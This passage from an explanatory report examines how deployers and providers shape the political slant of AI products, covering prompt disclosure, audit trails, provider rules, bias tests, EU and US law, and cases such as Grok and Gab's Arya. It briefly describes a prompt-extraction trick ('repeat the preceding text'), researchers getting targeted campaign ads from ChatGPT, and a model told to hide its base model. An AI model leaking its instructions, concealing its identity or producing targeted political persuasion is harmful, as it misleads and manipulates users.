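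But to rely on a certificate, the public must trust a standard of neutrality that somebody else applied to a text the public cannot read. A certificate can also go out of date quickly. Neumann and colleagues traced changes to Grok's prompt in July 2025. On July 9, xAI deleted the instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. It added a similar one on July 12, and on July 15 it told Grok not to take its answers from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. A certificate issued on July 8 would have been out of date the next day. Outsiders could follow these edits because xAI publishes the prompt.

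The public record of system prompts is incomplete. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and apps since August 2024, but that the published text omits descriptions of some tools and the updates do not apply to the API. It found no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

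The leaks also weaken the argument for keeping system prompts secret. Lin and colleagues could study major products because the leaked prompts were already on GitHub, where attackers and competitors can read them too. For those products, secrecy mostly keeps the instructions from ordinary users. It may work better for a small deployer like the Courier, whose prompt few people have tried to extract.

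A deployer can also show its prompt to a customer without publishing it. Under the memo on unbiased AI, American agencies may ask vendors for their system prompts, and may ask resellers about any prompts, fine-tuning and filters they have added. These requests are optional, and the memo's minimum set of documents does not include prompts. Lawfare criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Agencies have begun to apply the memo, and the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gives its contracting staff instructions on applying it. A newspaper that buys a finished assistant could ask its vendor for the same information in the contract.

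Combining several forms of disclosure probably works best for political instructions. Neumann and colleagues suggest a short summary for users, with the full details in the settings. The Courier could publish every instruction about its reporting, its editorial line and the length of answers, and keep only its rules against abuse private, showing them to a confidential reviewer. To judge the assistant's answers, readers need to know that it relies on the paper's own archive, and that information would be of little use to attackers.

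Whichever route a deployer chooses, the reviewer should test the product's answers as well as read its instructions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that a developer's claim of neutrality is "not a disclosure" if nobody can check it against how the product treats different users. An instruction to "be neutral" would not meet that standard until someone had compared the product's answers to landlords with its answers to tenants.

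### Reconstructing an answer from an audit trail

Suppose a reader complains in June about an answer she received on March 3, and the Courier has changed its prompt twice since then. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a dated record of every change to a product, including who approved it and why. Part of the Courier's record might look like this.

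| Date | Event | What the entry records |
|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Fine-tuning | Version of the base model, version of the set of training articles, settings |
| January 20 | Approval | Test results, who allowed the release, any conditions |
| February 2 | Prompt change | Version 7 replaces version 6, who changed it and why |
| February 20 | Archive update | New version of the searchable index |
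| March 3 | Answer | Time, product version, codes computed from the question and the reply |

Working backwards from March 3, the reviewer finds from the latest entries before the answer that the assistant was using the model fine-tuned in January, version 7 of the prompt and the February index. If the newspaper kept those files and the provider still offers the base model, she can rebuild the assistant and ask the question again several times. She can then restore version 6 of the prompt and see whether the lean disappears.

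This last step matters because a trail records the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could see from the trail which model and prompt were live and who had approved them, but they would still have to examine logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got that advice.

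A deployer under suspicion might be tempted to rewrite its records. To make this detectable, Ojewale and colleagues link the entries with a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the input changes:

code of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, code of entry *n* − 1)

If someone alters the February 2 entry, the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. The newspaper could still recompute the whole chain to hide the change, so an outside body should hold a dated copy of the latest code. The chain also does not show prompt changes that nobody recorded.

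The Courier's audit trail covers only its own layers. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies in a supply chain exchange signed references to their records, along with a few harmless details such as the model's version, and keep the rest private. A provider could use such a reference to confirm that its hidden system message was the same in March as in June without revealing it.

Readers' privacy limits how much the trail should hold. The researchers' sample software stores codes for questions and replies instead of the text. If a reader saved the exact reply, the Courier could confirm that its assistant produced it, but nobody could recover a lost reply from its code. Storing full conversations would solve that problem but give the Courier a file of its readers' political questions. It could ask readers' permission to keep the text, or delete it after a few months, which would leave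 enough time for most complaints.

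## Providers' rules for customers, and cases that tested them

An audit trail can show what the Courier told its assistant to do on March 3. Whether the newspaper had the right to do it depends on both the law and the provider's rules. Providers train their models to follow some of these rules, so the model should refuse a forbidden instruction from anyone. Other rules appear only in the terms of use, and a model may readily help a customer break them. The provider can enforce those rules only if it notices a violation.

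### May a product take a side?

OpenAI trains its models to treat contested questions objectively by default, but a developer can change this. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec gives the example of a developer who tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, OpenAI wants the model to say no and argue against it, and would count offering several perspectives instead as a mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer has changed the default.

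OpenAI holds its own products to a stricter standard. In ChatGPT, the model must not let other companies' customisation introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, API customers to follow its principles on transparency and customisation. If local law forces the model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each answer what kind of information is missing and why. If the Courier chose to leave out the case for a rent cap, OpenAI's rules would not require it to tell readers.

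A deployer can also tell the model to hide which model it is built on. In another example from 2025, a company has fine-tuned GPT-4, named the result Fred, and told it not to reveal the connection. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers it, Fred should reply that it isn't sure. OpenAI wants the model to follow such an instruction rather than enforce truthfulness itself, even though it warns the developer that misleading people may violate the usage policies.

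These examples may have changed in the October 2026 edition. Mowshowitz found its "red line" principles unchanged, and Newsroom America reports that developers still direct their applications within limits OpenAI sets. But Mowshowitz's comparison of the two editions has separate entries on lying and on picking a side, so a deployer should check both points in the current text.

Anthropic sets different limits on deception. The constitution by Askell and Carlsmith lets an operator adjust Claude's default of giving balanced answers, give it another name and personality, and keep the instructions private. Claude may decline to say which model a product uses, but it should not deny being Claude. Regardless of the operator's prompt, it should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their interests.

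OpenAI trains its models to refuse to write political content designed to manipulate the views of particular people or demographic groups, no matter who asks. The model should decline, for example, to write posts that use young Britons' economic anxieties to stir up anti-government feeling. It may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech addresses a general audience. It should give only general arguments even to a man who states his age and family circumstances and asks it to change his vote, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate.

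Under this rule, the Courier could have its assistant argue against rent caps to every reader, but could not have it frighten pensioners with arguments chosen for them. Memory makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose the newspaper's software adds a reader's age and housing situation to the prompt, and the newspaper separately instructs the model to tailor its case to the reader. Neither step specifies a target group, but together they produce tailored political persuasion.

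### Campaigning, and other uses that a contract forbids

Providers' contracts set most of the rules on campaigning. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether openly or by implication. Campaign staff may use the models for internal briefings or to draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use them to send different messages to different groups of voters, even if a person reviews each message first, or to run a public chatbot for voters.

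The model cannot enforce most of these rules. A request for a candidate's speech usually doesn't show whether one person will read it aloud or a program will send it to 100,000 voters. OpenAI has to detect the difference from other evidence, such as the pattern of requests on an account.

Oddly, the definition also makes the status of the Courier's assistant depend on who decides on the rent cap. The city council will decide, so an assistant that argues against the cap is not opposing a ballot measure. If the city called a referendum instead, the same assistant with the same prompt might become a prohibited campaign chatbot. The campaigning rules apply to all users and state no exception for newspapers, although newspapers routinely take sides in referendums.

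Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) set out a similar ban on using the company's products for campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic revisited these broad restrictions in its *Usage policy update*, which took effect in September 2025, and its current *Usage Policy* contains no general ban on open campaigning. The policy prohibits misleading information about candidates, parties and policies, and it prohibits products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions. It also bans concealing who sponsors content meant to influence public opinion. A political party could therefore run an honest, clearly labelled chatbot on Claude but not on an OpenAI model.

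The Courier's name appears above every answer, so readers know whose assistant they are using. But the newspaper would still break Anthropic's sponsorship rule if a landlords' association secretly paid for the assistant in order to turn readers against the cap, even if every answer were accurate.

Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the notice need not mention Anthropic or Claude, so white-labelling is compatible with the policy.

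Open-weight licences can be far more permissive. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard licence common in software. It lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence. It has no rules on politics, deception or disclosure. A newspaper that runs R1 on its own machines and sends readers only the answers distributes no copies, so the licence does not require it to mention DeepSeek. Meta's recent Llama licences are stricter and require products to display "Built with Llama", so an auditor at least knows where to look for a baseline.

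| What the deployer wants | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek R1, MIT licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue one side of an issue | Model complies; contract forbids campaigning and lobbying | Operator can adjust the default of balance; contract forbids misleading political claims | No restriction |
| Hide the base model | Model deflects if told to (2025 text); contract may forbid the deception | Model may decline to answer but should not deny being Claude | No restriction if no copies of the model change hands |
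| Run a campaign chatbot | Contract forbids it; model will still write general advocacy | No general ban; contract forbids hidden sponsorship | No restriction |
| Manipulate a chosen group of voters | Model should refuse | Model should not manipulate users; contract forbids manipulative products | No restriction |

Providers can make exceptions to their published terms. OpenAI may approve particular partners for uses it otherwise prohibits, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers. An outsider who finds an apparent breach may therefore not know whether the provider has allowed it.

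### How providers check on their customers

OpenAI used to review customers' applications before launch. According to the changelog of its usage policies, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. Two weeks later it dropped the requirement to register applications and said it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. A deployer can now release a product to the public without anyone at OpenAI having looked at its purpose, prompt or answers.

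The remaining check is monitoring of accounts in use. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes teams that look for election interference, attempts to discourage voting, and deception about the origin of AI-generated content, and that can restrict or close accounts. Anthropic's Safeguards Team can also warn customers or slow their access. These systems look for forbidden uses. The Courier's prompt contains nothing about rents, and its readers ask ordinary questions, so a monitor looking for campaigns or fraud would have no grounds to flag a slant against rent caps.

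Published findings from such monitoring contain little information about customers' products. Before the 2024 American election, Anthropic examined conversations on the free and Pro versions of its own chatbot. It found that fewer than 1% concerned elections and that a small proportion of these broke its rules, mainly the ban on campaigning then in force.

Around the same election, the Mozilla Foundation tested whether ChatGPT would enforce OpenAI's ban on campaigning. With an ordinary paid subscription, its researchers needed about five minutes to produce ads personalised for different kinds of voter. The result is too old to describe current models. It also shows only that the model did not refuse, and OpenAI might have acted later if someone had distributed such ads on a large scale.

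Providers also screen the data that customers upload for fine-tuning. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said its moderation tools would check training files for unsafe content. An editorial against rent control does not count as unsafe content, and the slanted economics answers that Graham and colleagues used passed the screening.

The rules also affect outsiders who want to run the checks that providers do not run. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards, but allow customers to use its models for evaluation and benchmarking. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised attempts to bypass its safeguards. An auditor is unlikely to break these rules by asking the Courier's assistant ordinary political questions, but takes a greater risk by trying to trick it into revealing a confidential prompt.

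### Tests of even-handedness

Both companies have published tests of political bias in their models. In October 2025 OpenAI described a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. It worded each topic in five ways, from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. An AI judge scored the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- escalating the user's political language;
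- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing to engage without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that answers were least objective on charged liberal questions. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so this estimate is a poor guide to how often its political answers are slanted.

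The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that OpenAI never defines "bias" and instead lists five behaviours to discourage. An assistant could avoid all five and still choose facts that favour one side, if the judge considered the coverage complete. OpenAI's election page, updated in October 2026, still refers to the 2025 test, describes the test's purpose in terms of ChatGPT's answers, and reports no results for products built on the API.

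Anthropic's November 2025 test uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped both sides equally well, and also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

Anthropic tested its own models with the system prompt from its public chatbot and Grok 4 with the one xAI had published, but it tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system prompt. A gap of a few points could come from the prompts as easily as from the models. The scores also apply to models that the companies have since replaced.

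Neither test covers customers' products. A score of 95% for Claude with Anthropic's prompt does not apply to Claude with the Courier's prompt, archive and memory. But Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions, so the newspaper could run the same test on its finished assistant and on the base model. It would need to add question pairs on local issues such as rents, since the published topics come mainly from American politics.

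### Customers' products that came to light

The clearest case of a provider enforcing its rules against a customer is Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. A political action committee supporting Phillips commissioned it from Delphi, a start-up that makes digital copies of people, and Delphi built it on OpenAI's technology. The bot told visitors that it was an AI and not Phillips.

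OpenAI had recently reaffirmed that it did not let people build applications for campaigning and lobbying while it studied personalised persuasion. In January 2024, days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account after The Washington Post reported on the bot, and Delphi took the bot offline. OpenAI cited its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent.

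Because the product advertised its purpose, nobody had to score its answers or compare them with a baseline. Nobody showed that it had changed a voter's mind. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, although the committee had chosen the bot's political aim. The committee had already asked Delphi to replace OpenAI's model with open-source technology. If the bot had run on downloaded weights, no provider could have stopped it by suspending an account.

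Gab's instructions to Arya became public in April 2024, when users found that asking the assistant to repeat the preceding text made it print its system prompt. The prompt described Arya as unbiased and impartial, but also instructed it to believe that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated and that climate change is a scam. Several users obtained much the same text, so it is unlikely to have been a hallucination.

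The prompt shows that Gab asked for these positions, but it does not show how much of Arya's measured slant came from the base model. Arya was still in service after the publicity, when The Washington Post tested it in June 2026.

In August 2025 Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company, launched a search assistant built on the API of the AI search company Perplexity, but changed the sources it used. Reporters at Axios asked this assistant and Perplexity's public search the same political questions. Truth Social's version relied heavily on conservative outlets, above all Fox News, while Perplexity's own drew on a wider range. Perplexity said that customers can choose which sources the system uses, and defended the selection as Truth Social's decision for its own audience.

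This is the closest to a proper audit of any customer's product described here, because the reporters could use Perplexity's public product as a baseline. The baseline was imperfect, since that product may differ from Perplexity's API in other ways. The reporters also asked only a few questions. Other reporters found that the assistant contradicted Trump despite its narrow sources, including on the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. A list of permitted outlets shows what a deployer selected, but the model can still report facts from those outlets that the deployer dislikes.

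Earlier that year, Perplexity had itself altered another company's model, DeepSeek's R1, which tended to refuse questions on subjects the Chinese government censors or to answer them with official talking points. In February 2025 Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776. Human experts had identified about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity trained the model to answer questions about them, using some 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then tested the model on more than 1,000 further examples and reported that the censorship was gone and that the model reasoned as well as before.

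R1 1776 is the only one of these cases in which a customer altered the weights and said so. Perplexity disclosed the change because it saw it as an improvement, and the MIT licence let it modify the model without DeepSeek's permission. An audit that used the original R1 as its baseline would record a large political shift, but the same shift would be a correction if the audit compared answers with the historical record on an event such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

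Perplexity's published checks of R1 1776 focused on censored topics and reasoning. In the economics experiments by Graham and colleagues, training on a narrow subject changed answers on many others, so R1 1776's answers may also have changed on questions unrelated to China. Perplexity would have had to test those questions separately to find out.

### Grok, where one company controlled every layer

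xAI trains Grok, writes its system prompts and runs it on X, the social network it shares an owner with. On May 14, 2025, Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor the bot around the clock.

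On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X. xAI deleted posts and temporarily disabled the bot's replies. Four days later, it blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. As a result, extremist posts by users could shape its replies. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault, and that it had identified the harmful lines by removing instructions and testing again.

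xAI could trace the cause without asking another company. Had the same thing happened at the newspaper, the provider, a software vendor and the Courier's engineers might each have held part of the evidence, and each would have had a reason to suspect the others.

Because xAI controlled every layer, the public also had to rely on its account. Anyone could see the replies and, after May, the prompts that xAI chose to publish, but outsiders could not repeat its July tests on the withdrawn code. xAI's explanation is plausible, but blaming a few lines of code is more convenient for the company responsible than admitting a fault in the model.

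| Case | Layer changed | How it came to light | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean.Bot, January 2024 | Persona and instructions | Openly advertised; press report | OpenAI suspended Delphi |
| Arya, April 2024 | System prompt | Users extracted the text | Gab kept the product in service |
| R1 1776, February 2025 | Fine-tuning | Perplexity announced it | No action needed |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Users saw irrelevant replies | xAI reversed the change |
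| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions and users' posts | Users saw extremist replies | xAI removed the code |
| Truth Social search, August 2025 | Retrieved sources | Reporters compared cited links | Perplexity defended the customer's choice |

### Why the known cases cannot be counted

The cases prove that companies have altered the political behaviour of AI products through prompts, sources and fine-tuning. They cannot show how common this is, because the number of known cases depends on how many changes occur and on how likely each one is to come to light:

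known cases = actual cases × share discovered

Four of the cases in the table involve a customer's product. The total number of such changes would be about eight if the public hears of half of them, or about 400 if it hears of one in a hundred. The cases provide no basis for choosing between these figures.

The share of changes that are discovered must also vary greatly by type. One deployer announced its change, one product openly served a campaign, and another revealed its prompt on request. Truth Social's assistant displayed links that reporters could compare, and Grok's replies were too strange to miss. There would be no such clues if a bank's help-desk assistant described a tax proposal slightly less favourably than its base model would.

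Fine-tuning probably accounts for the most undiscovered cases, because users cannot extract a slant from a model's weights as they extracted Arya's prompt. The company behind the only fine-tuning case in the table wanted people to know about it, so the lack of exposed cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

Case reports are more useful for designing audits. An auditor can reproduce a known change, such as Truth Social's restriction on sources, in a test product, first at full strength and then in milder versions, to find the weakest version the audit still detects. If the audit then finds nothing in a real product, that is evidence against similar changes of at least that strength, but not against weaker ones.

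## What the law requires of providers and deployers

Providers' contracts limit what the Courier may do with a model, but they do not require the newspaper to test its assistant for slant. Any such duty would have to come from the law. The European Union has the most detailed rules, mainly in its AI Act. The United States relies on older consumer protection law, which a federal agency now proposes to apply to politically slanted AI.

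### Who is the provider in Europe?

Suppose first that the Courier's city is in the EU. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most duties on a system's "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" only uses a system in its work. The Courier is probably the assistant's provider, even though it never trained a base model, because it fine-tuned a model, wrote a prompt, connected an archive and put its masthead on the result. The company that supplied the base model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. If the newspaper had bought a vendor's standard assistant and only added its logo, it would fit the definition of a provider less well.

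Article 25 of the Act deals with companies that take over a system somebody else has already put on the market. Such a company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

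"High-risk" covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, so rebranding a chatbot that answers questions about rents has no effect under Article 25. Where the article applies, the original provider must give the new provider the information and technical access it can reasonably expect, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. OpenAI could argue that its ban on campaign chatbots meets this exception.

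Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. A system's intended purpose depends on what its provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Nobody at the Courier set out to sway voters, so a slant from old leading articles would not make the assistant high-risk, even if it changed many votes. The rent cap is also a decision for the council, not a public vote. If the city called a referendum and the newspaper promoted its assistant as a voice for the No campaign, the assistant would fall under Annex III.

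The Courier would then have to manage the system's risks, examine its training data for biases that could harm fundamental rights, keep logs and register the system in an EU database. It would assess its own compliance, because the Act requires no outside assessor for this use. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A campaign chatbot for an election before the new date does not have to meet them.

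### Fine-tuning and the one-third line

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. A customer that retrains a model heavily enough becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on these duties for it. The indicative threshold in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

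Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it processes. Fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so the share of compute is roughly the share of tokens. Suppose that the base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, and that the Courier trains it three times over on 4,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. That makes 12 million tokens:

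12 million / 15 trillion = 0.0000008

The newspaper would need over 400,000 times as much training to reach the one-third threshold. The 200 economics answers that Graham and colleagues used came to about 183,000 tokens per training run, and on the same assumption they would have needed 27 million times as much. Yet those runs shifted GPT-4.1's answers in all ten unrelated categories.

If a customer cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is one of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. If the Courier's model had 70 billion weights, its fine-tuning would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, thousands of times less than the lower figure.

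A compute threshold is easy to apply, and it spares small companies paperwork designed for model developers. But it measures how much training was done, while a shift in opinions depends largely on what the training examples have in common. If the Courier crossed the threshold, it would have to document its modification and the new training data, but for an ordinary model it would not have to check which way the answers lean politically.

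Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, including the large-scale distortion of people's beliefs. This is the closest the AI Act's rules come to a test for opinion influence. This assessment covers the base model's possible effects on large populations, so it would not detect how a newspaper's archive later changed the model's answers about rents.

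### Manipulation and transparency

Article 5 of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans some practices whether or not a system is high-risk. Nobody may sell or use AI that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break this rule without intending the harm.

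The ban would probably not cover the Courier's slant. Nobody designed a technique, and a one-sided paragraph does not obviously impair a reader's ability to decide. The Act's preamble singles out harms to health and finances, and a changed view of rent policy fits neither well. A product that used stored facts about elderly tenants to frighten them out of voting would come much closer to being banned.

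The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text so that software can detect it, though the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply. A company that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Lawyers could argue over whether a private reply to one reader counts as publication. If it does, the Courier cannot rely on the exception, because its staff do not review answers before readers see them.

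Under these duties, the reader learns that a machine wrote the paragraph, but not which base model produced it, what the newspaper's prompt contains or which way its training articles lean. Knowing that advice comes from a machine may not protect her much. The analysts in Anthropic's trial knew they were working with an AI agent and still sided with it 86% of the time.

### When the Digital Services Act reaches a chatbot

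Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires large online platforms and search engines to assess every year the risks that their services pose to civic discourse and elections, among other things, and to act on what they find. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. The companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met these duties, and approved researchers can ask for data.

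A chatbot comes under these rules if it is part of a designated service or if the Commission designates the chatbot itself. Grok is built into X, a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had assessed the risks of adding it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. That is well above the threshold, but in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. The duties begin only four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation.

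The Courier's assistant searches only the newspaper's archive and has far fewer than 45 million users. The threshold also applies to each service separately. If a thousand small products with 100,000 users each ran on the same slanted base model, the slant could reach 100 million people without any of the products' providers having to assess its effect on elections.

### The American theory of deception

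If the Courier is in an American city instead, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives.

Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique, describes how the FTC applies this test to political slant. The FTC reasons that AI companies have represented, in their marketing and through the nature of the product, that their systems aim for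 the best possible output, and that consumers rely on this and mostly do not check the answers. It concludes that a company misleads consumers if it secretly steers its system towards some other goal.

The company's motive makes no difference. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists compliance with state law, public pressure over sensitive outputs and the developer's own policy preferences among the motives the FTC has in mind. The FTC does not object to hallucinations, which it attributes to the limits of the technology. It also exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and restrictions imposed for cybersecurity.

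A company can avoid the problem by telling users what it has done. The FTC text reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) requires the company to make clear that it is prioritising objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. Inside Privacy (2026) adds that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change those expectations and cannot be buried in the terms of service. For the Courier, a line such as "This assistant argues the Courier's position on housing" above each answer might be enough.

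Such a disclosure would help the newspaper's legal position more than its readers' independence, because it could end the deception without removing the influence. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people about a slanted writing assistant, or told them afterwards, their attitudes still shifted about as much as those of people who weren't told.

### Still a proposal, and its reach is unclear

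The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is officially still a proposal. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it and took public comments until July 31, but they had not issued a final version by early December. A final version would not create new legal duties, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* ranks policy statements as the least binding of the FTC's tools. Even without a final version, the agency could sue a company under Section 5 and ask a court to accept the statement's legal theory.

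The proposal is about "AI companies", and the official summary refers to companies that "market" AI systems. A newspaper that offers an assistant under its own name markets an AI system, and Section 5 has never applied only to manufacturers, so the theory seems to cover deployers. However, the marketing that the FTC quotes as evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which all train their own models. To win a case against the Courier, the FTC would need to show what the Courier had led its readers to expect.

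The name on the product matters here because it shapes what users expect. A reader might expect a box labelled "Ask the Courier" to share the newspaper's outlook, so a lean against rent caps may not surprise her. A bank's help desk has no known editorial line, so if the bank instructed its assistant to criticise a proposed bank tax whenever customers asked about fees, the assistant would depart much further from what they expect.

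An accidental slant does not fit the theory well. As ZwillGen reads the statement, the FTC would ask whether a company deliberately made its system's answers worse to serve some other goal. The Courier's slant is neither the deliberate steering that the FTC condemns nor the kind of hallucination that it excuses. If an audit revealed the slant and the newspaper left it in place, there would be a stronger case that it was intentional. Under this proposal, a deployer that never tests its product could therefore face less legal risk than one that finds a slant and doesn't correct it.

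### Free speech, and who decides what is accurate

Civil liberties groups, free-market advocates and civil rights organisations all criticised the proposal, for different reasons. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) argues that a developer's choices about what its model may write are editorial decisions protected by the First Amendment. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court held that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange posts, and that the government may not correct the resulting balance of views. The ACLU regards using AI to screen tenants or job applicants, by contrast, as conduct that the law may regulate.

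The best reply is that deception law prohibits only false claims about a product's slant, not the slant itself. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, supports this part of the FTC's reasoning but criticises much of the rest. Sayyed, who once directed the FTC's policy planning office, writes that a company is liable when what it delivers differs from what it represents, and notes that *Moody* did not settle whether training an AI model counts as expression.

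This reply is strong when a company has made a specific promise. If the Courier advertised that its editors had no influence over the answers, and its prompt told the model to follow the editorial line, the advertisement would be false regardless of anyone's views on rent control. The reply is much weaker when the FTC has to infer the promise. Sayyed regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, exaggeration that buyers don't take literally, and wants surveys or other evidence of what consumers understood. The FTC points out that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed argues that this may be evidence of reliance, but not of what people expect of a model's training.

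In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine the government applying the same policy to newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers had promised the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups expect everyone to find this outrageous. Their comparison is a practical problem for the Courier, whose assistant is both an AI product and part of a newspaper. TechFreedom, a think tank, draws a similar comparison with encyclopedias and cable news, whose promises of fairness and balance the FTC has declined to police because nobody can verify them objectively.

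A defender of the FTC could answer that a newspaper's opinions are easier to see than an assistant's. Subscribers can read the editorials, and everyone gets the same edition, whereas an assistant's instructions are hidden and two users who ask the same question may get different answers. But this argument supports telling users facts about the product, not letting an agency decide which answers are accurate. The digital-rights groups accept that some factual disclosures may be constitutional. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information".

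One proposal is to make companies publish their system prompts. Because a prompt is already written, publishing it would not force a company to describe its politics in the government's words. Publication would reveal instructions like the ones Gab gave its chatbot Arya, but not a political lean learned in fine-tuning.

### Enforcement, evidence and the missing default

Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, agree with the FTC that a growing patchwork of state AI laws burdens business. But they argue that to enforce the policy, officials would have to compare each company's stated ideology with its code and outputs, and would end up judging whether a model's politics were properly represented, a power that later administrations could use against other views. They also think users can look after themselves, since researchers and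 journalists publish tests of AI bias just as critics review video games.

Sayyed's proposed revision addresses the worry about officials judging ideology. The FTC would consider only claims it can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it had promised to avoid. An investigator could check whether the Courier's assistant really searches only the newspaper's archive without taking a view on rents. However, the FTC could not act against a lean in an assistant's answers if the company had made no false claim about the assistant.

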